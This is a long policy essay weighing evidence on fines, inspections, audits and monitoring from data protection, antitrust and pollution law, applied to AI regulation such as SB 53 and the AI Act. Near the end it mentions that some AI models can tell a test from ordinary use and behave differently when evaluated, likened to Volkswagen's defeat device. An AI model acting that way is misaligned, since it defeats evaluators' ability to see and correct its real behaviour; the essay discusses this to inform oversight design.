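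The AI Act should avoid part of this problem. The European Commission will impose the fines itself, and an appeal to the EU's Court of Justice does not automatically suspend payment. In competition cases, companies that appeal usually have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

### Amazon changed its practices without paying

Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon in 2021 over its use of personal data for targeted advertising and ordered it to bring those practices into line with the law. In March 2026 the country's Administrative Court annulled the €746 million fine (Reuters, *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*, 2026). CNPD (2026) explains that the EU's Court of Justice had changed the relevant case law after the original decision, so the regulator had to consider whether Amazon had been negligent. The court upheld nearly all the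 regulator's findings about the advertising.

By the time of the hearing, Amazon had complied with the order. This change in conduct is better evidence than a share price, but it can't show how much the fine contributed. Amazon may have changed its practices because of the order, because it expected to lose the €746 million, or because it feared a second, larger fine if it continued. The regulator must now reconsider whether to impose a penalty, so Amazon could still be fined.

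Meta's record fine is even harder to use as a test. It concerned transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, which the Irish regulator also ordered Meta to suspend. Before the deadline, the EU and the United States agreed on a new legal framework that permitted the transfers, so nobody found out whether the fine or the order would have stopped Meta.

### Share prices after a GDPR fine

Because companies rarely disclose how they changed their practices after a fine, several researchers have looked at share prices instead. In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's shares would have moved given the rest of the market, and treat the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the effect of the event. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, applied this method to 25 fine announcements from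 2019. They started with 277 fines, kept those against listed companies with usable data, and left out 2020 because of the pandemic.

Between the day of the announcement and the third trading day after it, share prices fell by an average of 0.96% relative to the prediction. They fell in 19 of the 25 cases. The average fine was about 0.15% of the company's annual revenue, and in nearly every case the loss in market value was far larger than the fine. Ford and colleagues conclude that companies should expect a GDPR penalty to cost them much more than the fine itself.

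Twenty-five cases are weak evidence for that conclusion. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the period extended to the fifth day, and after ten days the average was slightly positive. Ford and colleagues also tried ten different periods and based their further analysis on the one with the largest fall. In one of their cases, a €2,000 fine against the bank BNP Paribas coincided with a drop of nearly €1 billion in its market value. The fine is very unlikely to have caused that drop. A movement of 1.5% over a few days is ordinary for a large bank, and the study has too few cases for such movements to average out.

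Later work hasn't settled the matter. *High-Profile GDPR Fines and Their Financial Impact on Listed Firms* (Orlando and Pulcini, 2025) looked only at fines above €1 million and found that reactions differed between companies, with some much more exposed than others. In competition law, *The Wealth Effects of the Abuse of Dominance Enforcement* (Ocepek, 2026) studied EU cases against dominant companies from 1990 to 2014 and found substantial effects only for the Commission's decisions, not for the courts' later rulings.

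Even a lasting fall in the share price would measure only what investors expect the fine and its consequences to cost. The fall could deter managers who own shares. But investors may also value a company less because they expect it to start complying and earn less from its data, in which case the fall is partly a sign that the fine worked.

### The $5 billion Facebook penalty

In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for misleading users about how much control they had over their personal information. Facebook paid the fine, which was about 9% of its revenue in 2018 and a little under a quarter of its profit that year. Relative to the company's size, it was much larger than any of the big GDPR fines.

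Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2% on the day in July when newspapers reported that the FTC had approved the settlement. Facebook had told investors in April that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion, so the share price already reflected most of the cost. The rise shows that investors had feared a harsher outcome, such as a larger fine or stricter limits on the business. It doesn't prove that the penalty was too small, as some critics concluded.

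Whether the penalty changed Facebook's conduct is disputed. The settlement also required a privacy committee on the company's board, outside assessments, and regular certifications of compliance by Mark Zuckerberg, so any improvement could have come from those requirements. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the new order, and proposed tighter restrictions. Meta rejected the allegation. The 2019 penalty was for breaking a 2012 order that had carried no fine.

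In 2019, the FTC could seek a maximum civil penalty of a little over $42,000 per violation, far below the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53. It could still demand $5 billion from Facebook because a company that misleads millions of users may commit millions of violations, and $5 billion corresponds to only about 118,000 of them. Since Facebook settled, no court had to approve the number of violations. A frontier developer that skips one test before one release would commit far fewer violations, so its total fine under SB 53 would be much smaller despite the higher maximum per violation.

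### Changes in how companies handle data

Two studies measured conduct after the GDPR took effect, though both tested the law as a whole rather than its fines alone. *Value of Data to U.S. Public Firms* (Liu, 2024) followed 2,371 American companies over seven years. Those with larger legal departments, which Liu treats as the more affected group, reduced their data processing by 11% relative to the others, and their sales fell by 1.2%. Researchers at the University of East Anglia and the University of Texas compared American companies by their exposure to the GDPR and found that the law significantly reduced data breaches. Exposed companies also lost 0.6% to 1.1% of their market value in the week the law became enforceable.

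No regulator had yet imposed a large GDPR fine at the time, so if penalties caused any of the change, the threat was enough, at least at first. But companies also had new duties, including reporting breaches within 72 hours, and their customers had started asking about privacy. A company that cut its data processing because it had learned what the rules required would look the same in Liu's data as one that feared losing 4% of turnover.

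To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare companies that had the same duties but faced different fines. Most research on GDPR fines has not done this. The systematic review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes studies that compare the fines different countries impose for the same violation, or that use machine learning to predict the size of fines.

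### Cartel fines and the profits from price-fixing

In a cartel, companies that should compete agree to keep prices high. The overcharge is the difference between the price customers pay and the price they would have paid under competition. Economists can estimate the overcharge and compare the cartel's gain with the fine, but they cannot do this for most violations of data protection or AI law.

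In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012), John Connor and Robert Lande added up the sanctions on cartels in the United States, counting company fines, damages paid to customers, and a money value for managers' prison terms. The total was 9% to 21% of what they calculated was necessary to deter cartels, and they recommended raising sanctions to roughly five times the existing level. In *Fines Against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (2011), Emmanuel Combe and Constance Monnier examined 64 cartels that the European Commission had fined since 1975 and estimated that those fines were also generally too low to deter.

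Both conclusions depend on the size of the overcharge. In an earlier survey, Connor and Lande found average overcharges of 31% to 49% and a median of 22% to 25%. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni object in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?* (2015) that the survey's data are estimates, made with different methods and distorted by a few extreme values and publication bias. After correcting for these problems, they estimate a mean of about 15% and a median of about 16%.

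Whether a fine deters a cartel depends heavily on the size of the overcharge. Suppose a European cartel has sales of €100 million a year and lasts five years. Under the Commission's 2006 guidelines, the basic fine could reach 30% of annual sales for each year, plus 25% of one year's sales, or €175 million. If the overcharge is 16% of sales, the cartel gains €80 million, so the fine deters it only if the chance of paying is above 46%. At 23%, the gain is €115 million and the chance has to be above 66%. At 40%, the gain is €200 million, so the fine wouldn't deter the cartel even if detection were certain.

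Peter Bryant and E. Woodrow Eckard estimated in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (1991) that a US cartel had at most a 13% to 17% chance of detection in a given year. At 15% a year, the chance over five years is about 56%. At that probability, the maximum fine would deter the cartel if overcharges match Boyer and Kotchoni's estimate, but not if they match Connor and Lande's median. The result also changes if the fine is below the maximum or if the company has to pay damages as well.

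These studies compare the estimated gain from a cartel with the penalty and infer what a rational company would do. None of them measured whether companies formed fewer cartels when fines rose. Their data also exclude undetected cartels, which may have been more or less profitable than the ones authorities caught.

Repeat offending looks like more direct evidence, but researchers disagree about how to count it. Connor has listed many companies that took part in several cartels and argues that fines failed to deter them. Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett of the US Justice Department's antitrust division answered in *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011) that they knew of no company convicted in the United States since 1999 that had then joined another cartel there. Much of the disagreement is about timing. A chemical company that ran three cartels at once and was then caught in all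 of them hadn't ignored a fine, because it hadn't yet received one. The American record is also weak evidence that fines in particular deter cartels, since managers there faced prison as well.

### Fines for pollution

Environmental agencies regularly measure conduct at many sites, and the other fields mostly lack such data. In the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency sharply raised its penalties for mishandling hazardous waste. Sarah Stafford found in *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (2002) that violations fell afterwards, but by little compared with the size of the increase. Her model also accounted for inspections, because a violation enters the records only if an inspector finds it. The new penalties applied across the country, so there was no unaffected group of companies for comparison, and other changes in those years could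 have affected the result in either direction.

*Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) uses better data, covering 2,400 serious violations at 1,001 large industrial plants in 29 American states from January 2000 to May 2006. The plants discharged wastewater under permits and reported their own discharges, apparently with reasonable accuracy, so authorities easily learned of most violations. Fines were rare and small, with 341 issued between 1999 and 2006 and a median of $5,000.

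Shimshack and Ward couldn't observe the penalty each plant expected, so they predicted it from the fines the same state had imposed on other plants over the previous year. A 10% rise in the expected penalty reduced violations by about 1.5% to 2% among plants that seldom violated, and by 0.8% to 1% among those with at least four months of violations. Fines therefore changed conduct, including at plants that hadn't been fined. But a state can raise the predicted penalty by imposing either larger fines or more frequent ones, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of size.

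Shimshack and Ward's main finding is that, by their calculation, an additional sanction deterred about ten times as many violations when directed at infrequent violators as when directed at frequent ones. Frequent violators were in serious violation in 13% of months, against 0.4% for the other plants. A regulator that threatens a frequent violator therefore has to carry out the threat about 32 times as often, and each sanction takes staff time, negotiation and sometimes a court case. Yet regulators fined frequent violators about six times as much per violation.

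Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer come closer to defending the usual practice in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). They studied American air pollution rules, under which plants with repeated violations face higher fines and can become "high priority violators". In their model, a plant decides whether to invest in equipment to cut emissions, knowing that its record will affect how regulators treat it later. Regulators never removed the escalation, but the researchers simulated its removal while holding fines constant and found that pollution damage would rise by 164%. Part of that effect comes from a greater certainty of being caught, because priority status also brings closer scrutiny.

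The two results are compatible. Escalation gives a plant with a clean record more to lose, but Shimshack and Ward argue that such a plant must still expect some penalty for its first violation. New York's RAISE Act escalates penalties in a similar way, tripling the maximum after the first violation. It would lose much of its effect if the Attorney General routinely left first violations unpunished. The comparison is limited because a plant's managers could watch their state fine dozens of other plants, whereas the American AI laws cover only a handful of developers, and few of the duties they impose produce anything like a monthly discharge report.

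### Whether high fines have had a fair test

Supporters of larger fines can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that hardly anyone has tried them. The water pollution fines were small fractions of the legal maximum. France's old cap made a serious fine against Google impossible, and California's $1 million cap will do the same for frontier developers. The effect of a fine that works is also hard to detect, because the violations it prevents are never recorded. On this view, weak results from small fines don't show how a company would respond to a fine of 4% of turnover that it actually had to pay.

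The reply is correct for laws with low caps on fines, since no enforcement record under SB 53 could show that a $500 million penalty would fail. It is weaker for the GDPR, where regulators have had the 4% ceiling since 2018 and none of the ten largest fines came near it. Raising the ceiling to 8% would not have made the Irish courts confirm those fines sooner, or supplied the analysis of negligence that was missing in Luxembourg.

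The Facebook penalty is the closest to a fair test of larger fines, because it was very large and the company paid it. But it is a single case, and the penalty came with new compliance duties. Four years later, the regulator alleged further violations. The penalty may still have prevented worse violations, at Facebook or at companies that saw it pay, but nobody has a comparison that would show whether it did.

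## What stronger powers of detection achieve

In the worked example of a vague duty, raising the chance of a successful investigation from 0.3 to about 0.56 improved compliance as much as nearly doubling the fine. The obvious way to raise that chance is to inspect more often. Researchers tried this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the Gujarat Pollution Control Board supervises about 20,000 industrial plants and can order a plant's electricity to be disconnected.

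### Doubling the inspections

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to double the inspection rate at a group of plants. The board normally decides which plants to visit, but it had to assign these extra visits at random. The plants that received them complied only slightly more than the others.

A 2014 working-paper version of the study reports that the extra visits made the board more than twice as likely to cite these plants for breaking a pollution standard. But the board was no more likely to impose a costly penalty on them, or to find that they emitted at least five times the legal limit. Average emissions did not fall significantly.

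Much of the explanation is that the board reserved its harshest measures for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it could expect little worse than a letter. For such a plant, the extra visits raised p, the probability of detection, but the penalty F stayed close to zero.

Which plants the board inspected also mattered. When it chose for itself, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Random inspections mostly went to plants that the board had some reason not to visit. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of the board's choices, and calculated that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

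That figure comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result. It still counts against requiring equal or random inspections, a common reform meant to stop officials from using their discretion to spare friends or collect bribes. In Gujarat, such a rule would have made each inspection less effective. But the board had poor information about which plants polluted most, and the model implies that better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

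A frontier AI regulator has only a handful of companies to supervise, so it mainly has to choose which of their models, tests and internal uses to examine, rather than which companies. A rule that spread its attention evenly across these would probably waste much of it.

### Who pays the auditor

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat on a different source of information, private audits. In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the board. On paper, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

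Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Plants could hire auditors who would write favorable reports, so auditors with a reputation for leniency got more business.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed these incentives for about half of 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers visited unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched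 the engineers'.

The engineers also repeated readings at plants under the ordinary system, which showed how often auditors there had lied. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, as the table shows, whereas honest readings should be scattered widely.

| | Auditors' readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Engineers' readings in the same range |
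|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the ordinary system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that did not choose or pay them. This is good evidence that the problem had been the auditors' incentives more than their competence.

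Plants in the reformed system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution while moderately dirty ones changed little, as one would expect when the board reserved serious penalties for the dirtiest.

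Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that this part had an effect of its own. The parts also reinforce one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat readings. Higher pay without any checks would still allow auditors to take side payments.

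The two Gujarat experiments ran at the same time, under the same board and with the same penalties. Doubling inspections barely changed plants' emissions, but making reports more truthful reduced them. The board could already punish the worst polluters, but it couldn't reliably tell which plants they were.

An auditor can become dependent on the party it monitors even when somebody else appoints it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of air pollution in China, examines the companies that run cities' monitoring stations. Cities don't choose these companies, but a city can buy other services from the one assigned to it. Air pollution dropped around the time a city and its monitoring company signed such contracts. A reform affected these purchases where officials were still eligible for promotion but not where they were 58 or older, which suggests career motives. A similar reform for auditors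 of AI developers would have to cover consulting and other contracts as well as the audit fee.

### Measuring all the time, or one day in six

The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, relies far less on the judgement of inspectors or the honesty of auditors. Instruments in power plants' smokestacks record sulphur dioxide emissions hourly, and the plants report the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A plant must surrender one tradable allowance for each ton it emits in a year. If it has too few, it must make up the missing allowances and pay a penalty for each excess ton, which Congress set at $2,000 and linked to inflation. The EPA doesn't have to prove negligence or harm to collect the penalty.

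In the 1990s a plant short of allowances could usually buy one for less than $200. Breaking the rule therefore cost more than ten times as much as following it, detection was almost certain, and compliance was close to 100%. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013) that power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while the electricity generated from coal rose by 25%. Cheaper rail transport of low-sulphur coal explains part of the fall, so the programme did not cause all of it.

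All three levers were strong at once, so it is impossible to say how much the monitoring achieved alone. But the automatic fine would not have worked without it, because a regulator can charge a company by the ton only if both accept the measurement of tons.

Air quality monitoring under the US Clean Air Act is less complete. The EPA uses more than 1,200 monitoring sites to decide whether counties meet the national limits for particles in the air. Many of these sites sample only every sixth day, on a schedule the agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses 13 years of satellite observations to compare the days when the monitors were running with the days when they weren't.

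The satellite recorded 1.6% less particle pollution around these sites on monitored days. Nothing else in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. The difference disappeared when a monitor was shut down, and did not appear around sites that sampled every day. The average gap was small, about the same as between weekdays and weekends. It grew to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared in the same county after a period of clean air.

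Local governments seem to have helped. The penalties for exceeding the limits fall on whole counties, which can lose highway funding and face stricter rules for new factories. Officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to cut pollution on monitored days. Zou also found that the pattern came from cleaner air on those days, with no sign that polluters emitted more on other days to compensate. The monitoring reduced pollution, but only on about sixty days a year, and it made the rest of the year look cleaner than it was.

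In 1993 the EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year with sampling every sixth day and $41,000 with daily sampling. Across about 600 sites, sampling every sixth day saves around $12 million a year. A random schedule would have kept part of that saving and been harder to game, but the agency chose a fixed one because it was easier to administer.

A monitor also has to stay switched on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether American air monitors, which state and local agencies typically run, took fewer samples on days when those governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City sampled 33% less often on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, the study found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Under the Acid Rain Program, a plant gains nothing by turning off a smokestack instrument, because the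 EPA fills gaps in the data with estimates that become less favourable to the plant the more data are missing.

A developer that knows in advance when its AI model will be evaluated can tighten its safeguards for those weeks, so the evaluation has the same weakness as a published sampling calendar. A rule like the EPA's for missing data would be easier to apply to AI. An authority could treat a missing test record as a failed test, which would remove the advantage of not keeping one. Continuous measurement is harder to apply because the facts that can be logged automatically, such as a release date, are little help in judging whether a safeguard was adequate.

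### Cartel members who confess

A price-fixing agreement produces nothing that inspectors can measure, so antitrust authorities rely heavily on confessions. The US Justice Department's leniency programme had existed for years but drew only about one application a year until August 1993, when the department revised the terms. From then on, the first company to confess before an investigation had begun automatically received immunity, as did its cooperating employees. Applications soon rose to more than one a month.

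Nobody can count hidden cartels, so a rise in leniency applications doesn't prove that there are fewer cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, approaches the question indirectly, through the number of cartels discovered over time. If the new leniency terms made detection more likely, discoveries should jump at first, as existing cartels collapse. If the terms also discouraged new cartels, discoveries should later decline, because fewer cartels are left to discover.

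Miller applied this reasoning to every case the Justice Department brought over 20 years and found both the jump and the decline. The estimates suggest that the detection rate rose by roughly 60% and that the rate at which companies formed new cartels fell by about as much. These figures depend on the assumption that nothing else changed the number of cartels at the same time, but the department was also pursuing international cartels more actively and seeking larger fines.

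The European evidence is less favourable. Steffen Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) examined 61 cartels that the European Commission dealt with between 1990 and 2003, before and after the EU introduced its leniency programme in 1996. Brenner found that the programme gave the Commission more information and shortened its investigations by about a year and a half, but found no clear evidence that it made cartels less stable. *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014), a similar study of 67 European cases, used the number of words in the Commission's decision as a rough measure of how much the Commission had learned, and found that decisions were longer when a company had received full leniency.

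In the formula, the early European programme seems to have raised v, the chance of proving a violation in a case already under way, more than p. The difference in terms is a plausible explanation. Until 2002, European officials decided afterwards how large a reduction an informant deserved, so a company considering a confession could not know what it would receive. That year the Commission began guaranteeing full immunity to the first company to provide the evidence it needed, but Brenner's data end too soon to show much of the effect.

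Leniency also depends on the authority's own investigations, which it is meant to supplement. A company confesses because it fears that the authority or another member of the cartel will expose it first. If leniency applications take up so much staff time that the authority stops looking for cartels itself, companies have less reason to fear exposure, and the most stable cartels become safer. A frontier developer has no co-conspirators to expose it, so an offer of leniency would depend even more on the chance of discovery by other means.

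### Companies that look for their own violations

A company must decide whether to look for violations and whether to report the ones it finds. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed the second decision in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a developer discovers that it broke a promise in its safety framework, and that the fine is $1 million. If it stays silent and has a 10% chance of being caught, it expects to pay $100,000. It will report only if the authority charges self-reporters less than that, a discount of more than 90%. With a 50% chance of detection, a discount of just over half is enough. Stronger powers of detection therefore allow the authority to encourage self-reporting with a smaller discount.

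A company deciding whether to look for violations faces the problem Arlen described, that anything it finds could make it liable. In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico show that fines can still give companies the right incentives if they depend on how seriously a company investigated itself. A regulator usually can't observe that effort, so they propose judging it by signs such as how the company found the violation, whether it disclosed it, and what it did to correct it.

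The EPA has used a policy of this kind since 1995. It waives the punitive part of a fine when a company discovers a violation through systematic auditing, promptly reports it and corrects it. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations reported under the policy with those the EPA found itself, and concluded that the self-reported ones were relatively minor, with many concerning paperwork. Companies may have been reporting small violations and keeping quiet about large ones, but careful companies may also have smaller violations to report.

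Two studies by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel are more encouraging. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if the EPA had recently inspected them or taken action against them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators inspected them less. Managers who choose to confess may already have decided to improve, so the second result doesn't prove that the self-reporting policy caused the change. The first result fits Kaplow and Shavell's calculation, since a recent inspection gives a company reason to think that silence is risky. California has no such inspections under SB 53.

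### The GDPR's lead authorities

European data protection authorities have strong investigatory powers. They can demand information, enter premises and examine the equipment a company uses to process data. Their record shows that such powers may add little when an authority cannot finish its cases.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for most large American technology companies, so it drafts the decisions in their cross-border cases. The other national authorities can object to a draft. If the authorities can't agree, the dispute is settled by the European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this decentralised structure has made enforcement inconsistent and inefficient.

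Zhou gives the example of Meta, which rewrote its terms of service shortly before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 so that it could describe personalised advertising as part of its contract with users and avoid asking for their consent. The campaign group noyb complained on the first day of the new law. The Irish regulator accepted Meta's argument in a draft decision in October 2021. Other authorities objected that this would reduce the GDPR to a formality, and the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish regulator in December 2022. The regulator then fined Meta €390 million, more than four and a half years after the complaint.

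Meta had published the terms in this case, so nobody had to uncover anything. The authorities disagreed about the law, so clearer wording might have saved more time than any investigatory power. Other cases, such as the six-year Google inquiry, have been slow without such a fundamental dispute.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, counted 164 major cross-border cases that Ireland was responsible for and reported in 2021 that 98% were unresolved. The Irish regulator disputed this, and by its own figures, which cover all cross-border complaints, it had concluded well over half, many by amicable settlement. Both figures can be true if the regulator settles individual complaints quickly but takes years over cases that concern a company's whole business model. The business-model cases matter more for deterrence, because the company keeps the profits from the practice while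 the case continues.

The EU has since tried to speed up the system. A procedural regulation adopted in November 2025 gives the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision in a cross-border case, plus up to 12 more in the most complex cases. A simplified procedure has a 12-month limit. The lead authority must also share a summary of the main issues early, so that disagreements like the one over Meta's contract come up before the investigation ends. The regulation applies from April 2027, so there are no results yet.

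Deadlines should help where cases have stalled because nobody was in a hurry. But an authority that lacks staff may meet a deadline by investigating less thoroughly, and a court may then annul its decision. The AI Act avoids the lead-authority problem for general-purpose models by giving the AI Office sole responsibility, which Zhou expects to improve efficiency. But if the AI Office is slow, no other authority can take over or object.

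### Powers that nobody has time to use

To penalise a company for a hidden violation, an authority has to examine the right activity, recognise what is wrong and bring the case to a final decision. Suppose developers release 40 models a year and the authority has enough staff to examine four, chosen at random. If its examiners recognise a missing safeguard half of the time, and half of those cases reach a final decision, then p is 2.5%. A new legal power that let the examiners recognise every violation would raise p to 5%. Hiring enough people to examine 20 models would raise p to 12.5% without any new power.

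The figures are invented, and an authority that chose its four models as well as Gujarat's board chose its plants would do better than 2.5%. A power can also be useful without being exercised, since a company may answer an informal request more fully if it knows that an inspection could follow. But this works only while the company believes an inspection could happen, and companies that deal with an authority regularly will learn how many inspectors it has.

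Data protection authorities were short of technical staff from the start. The software company Brave reported in *Europe's Governments Are Failing the GDPR* (2020) that only a handful of the 28 national authorities had more than ten technology specialists, and that half had annual budgets of €5 million or less. The British authority was the largest, with about 680 staff, of whom only 3% worked on technology privacy problems. Brave had an interest in stronger enforcement because it competes with Google and had complained to regulators about it, but the staffing figures came from the authorities themselves.

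Information can go unused in the same way. Before the audit reform in Gujarat, the pollution board gave most audit reports only a cursory review because it didn't trust them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did nothing with the results. The quarterly risk summaries that SB 53 requires could also go unused if the Office of Emergency Services has nobody who can tell a thorough summary from an evasive one.

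An authority also needs technical skill to know what to test. American and European regulators had the power to test Volkswagen's diesel cars, and did so in laboratories on a standard driving cycle. But Volkswagen had installed software that detected the test and turned up the emission controls while it ran. The deception began to come to light after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust on the road. In 2014 the engineers reported that one of the Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

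Regulators could have run the same road test years earlier under the powers they already had. Evaluators of AI models have to guard against a similar failure even when the developer is honest, because some models can now distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave differently when tested (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

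## Studies that compare certainty with severity

The Gujarat experiments changed inspections and audits but not penalties, and most research on larger fines lacks a good measure of how likely a company was to pay one. Comparing certainty with severity requires measuring both for the same companies, which few studies have done. The best attempts use American water pollution data, because plants report their own pollution every month, whether or not an inspector visits.

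### Sanctions against chemical plants

The most direct comparison is *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2014), a working paper on 508 major chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. Each plant's permit limited how much solid material it could release in its wastewater. Earnhart and Friesen divided each month's discharge by the permitted amount, so a ratio of 1 means the plant was exactly at its limit. The average ratio was 0.32, and the highest was 9.08. Their estimates use 23,193 monthly observations from 406 of the plants.

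For each month, Earnhart and Friesen looked back over the previous year and measured certainty as the number of federal sanctions per plant per month, and severity as the average cost of the sanctions imposed. Earlier studies had often averaged fines over all plants, including those that paid nothing, which mixes the size of fines with their frequency. Earnhart and Friesen calculated both measures for the plant itself, to capture specific deterrence, and for the other major chemical plants in its state, to capture general deterrence. Sanctions were rare, at roughly one or two per thousand months of plant operation.

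In the basic model the levers multiply, so the benefit of raising one should depend on the level of the other. Earnhart and Friesen allowed for this by adding an interaction term, which is the product of the two measures. Leaving out control variables such as the season and the size of the plant, their estimate for sanctions against other plants is:

ln(discharge ratio) = 0.185 ln(C) − 0.127 ln(S) − 0.0196 ln(C) ln(S)

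C is the frequency of sanctions and S is their average size in dollars. The effect of more frequent sanctions is therefore 0.185 − 0.0196 ln(S), which changes sign when the average sanction is about $12,000. Increasing the frequency is associated with slightly more pollution if sanctions average $1,000, and with less if they average $1 million.

The table converts the estimates into the change in a plant's discharges when one measure rises by 10%. "Lowest" and "highest" are the two ends of the range in the data.

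| Measure that rises by 10% | Other lever at its lowest | Other lever at its highest |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of sanctions against other plants | 1.8% more pollution | 1.2% less |
| Size of sanctions against other plants | 0.1% more (could be chance) | 0.6% less |
| Frequency of the plant's own sanctions | 0.4% more (could be chance) | 3.8% less |
| Size of the plant's own sanctions | 1.1% more | 0.5% less |

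When certainty and severity were both at their highest, both reduced pollution, and certainty reduced it more. When both were at their lowest, more enforcement was associated with more pollution. Strong enforcement was unusual. For sanctions against other plants, the estimates imply that certainty and severity both reduced pollution in 26% of the monthly observations and both backfired in 69%. For a plant's own sanctions, both backfired in almost 99%, although the effect of certainty was too small to rule out chance.

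Those percentages make enforcement look worse than the evidence warrants. In most months, regulators had not sanctioned any comparable plant in the state during the previous year, so there was no average sanction size to measure, and Earnhart and Friesen had to fill in a very small number. The 99% figure therefore mostly describes plants that had received no sanction. "More pollution" also doesn't usually mean a violation, since a plant that goes from 32% of its limit to 33% is still well within the law.

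The result also depends on how researchers measure certainty. When Earnhart and Friesen measured it by inspections instead of sanctions, neither certainty nor severity had a detectable effect. They argue that inspections are the wrong measure, because a regulator can sanction a plant based on the plant's own reports without visiting, and can also visit, find a violation and do nothing. This argument is good and applies to much of the older research, which counted inspections because the data were easy to get.

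The ranking of certainty and severity changed as the research progressed. The EPA's *Certainty of Punishment vs. Severity of Punishment* (2013), a seminar announcement, reported preliminary results in which the two were about equally effective. Like the 2014 working paper, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen 2023), published in *Land Economics*, finds that both work when both are high, with certainty more effective, and that raising them is counterproductive when both are low. But its subtitle and abstract no longer mention the "crowding out" of people's own motivation to comply, the explanation that the working paper had put in its title.

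### Why more enforcement might backfire

In the working paper's account, managers get some satisfaction from obeying the law, which economists call a "warm glow". Threats reduce that satisfaction, and they reduce it fastest when enforcement is weak to begin with. The earlier condition for compliance, c < p(v − k)F, then gains a term:

c < p(v − k)F + w

Here w is the amount a company would spend on compliance because its managers want to comply, and it falls as p or F rises.

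Suppose the fine is $10,000, the duty is perfectly clear, and the regulator doubles the chance of a fine from 10% to 20%. The expected fine rises from $1,000 to $2,000. If managers would have spent another $5,000 out of conviction, but resent the new threat and will now spend only $3,000, the total incentive drops from $6,000 to $5,000. With a fine of $100,000, the same increase in probability would add $10,000, which is more than the managers' goodwill was worth in the first place. (The figures are invented.)

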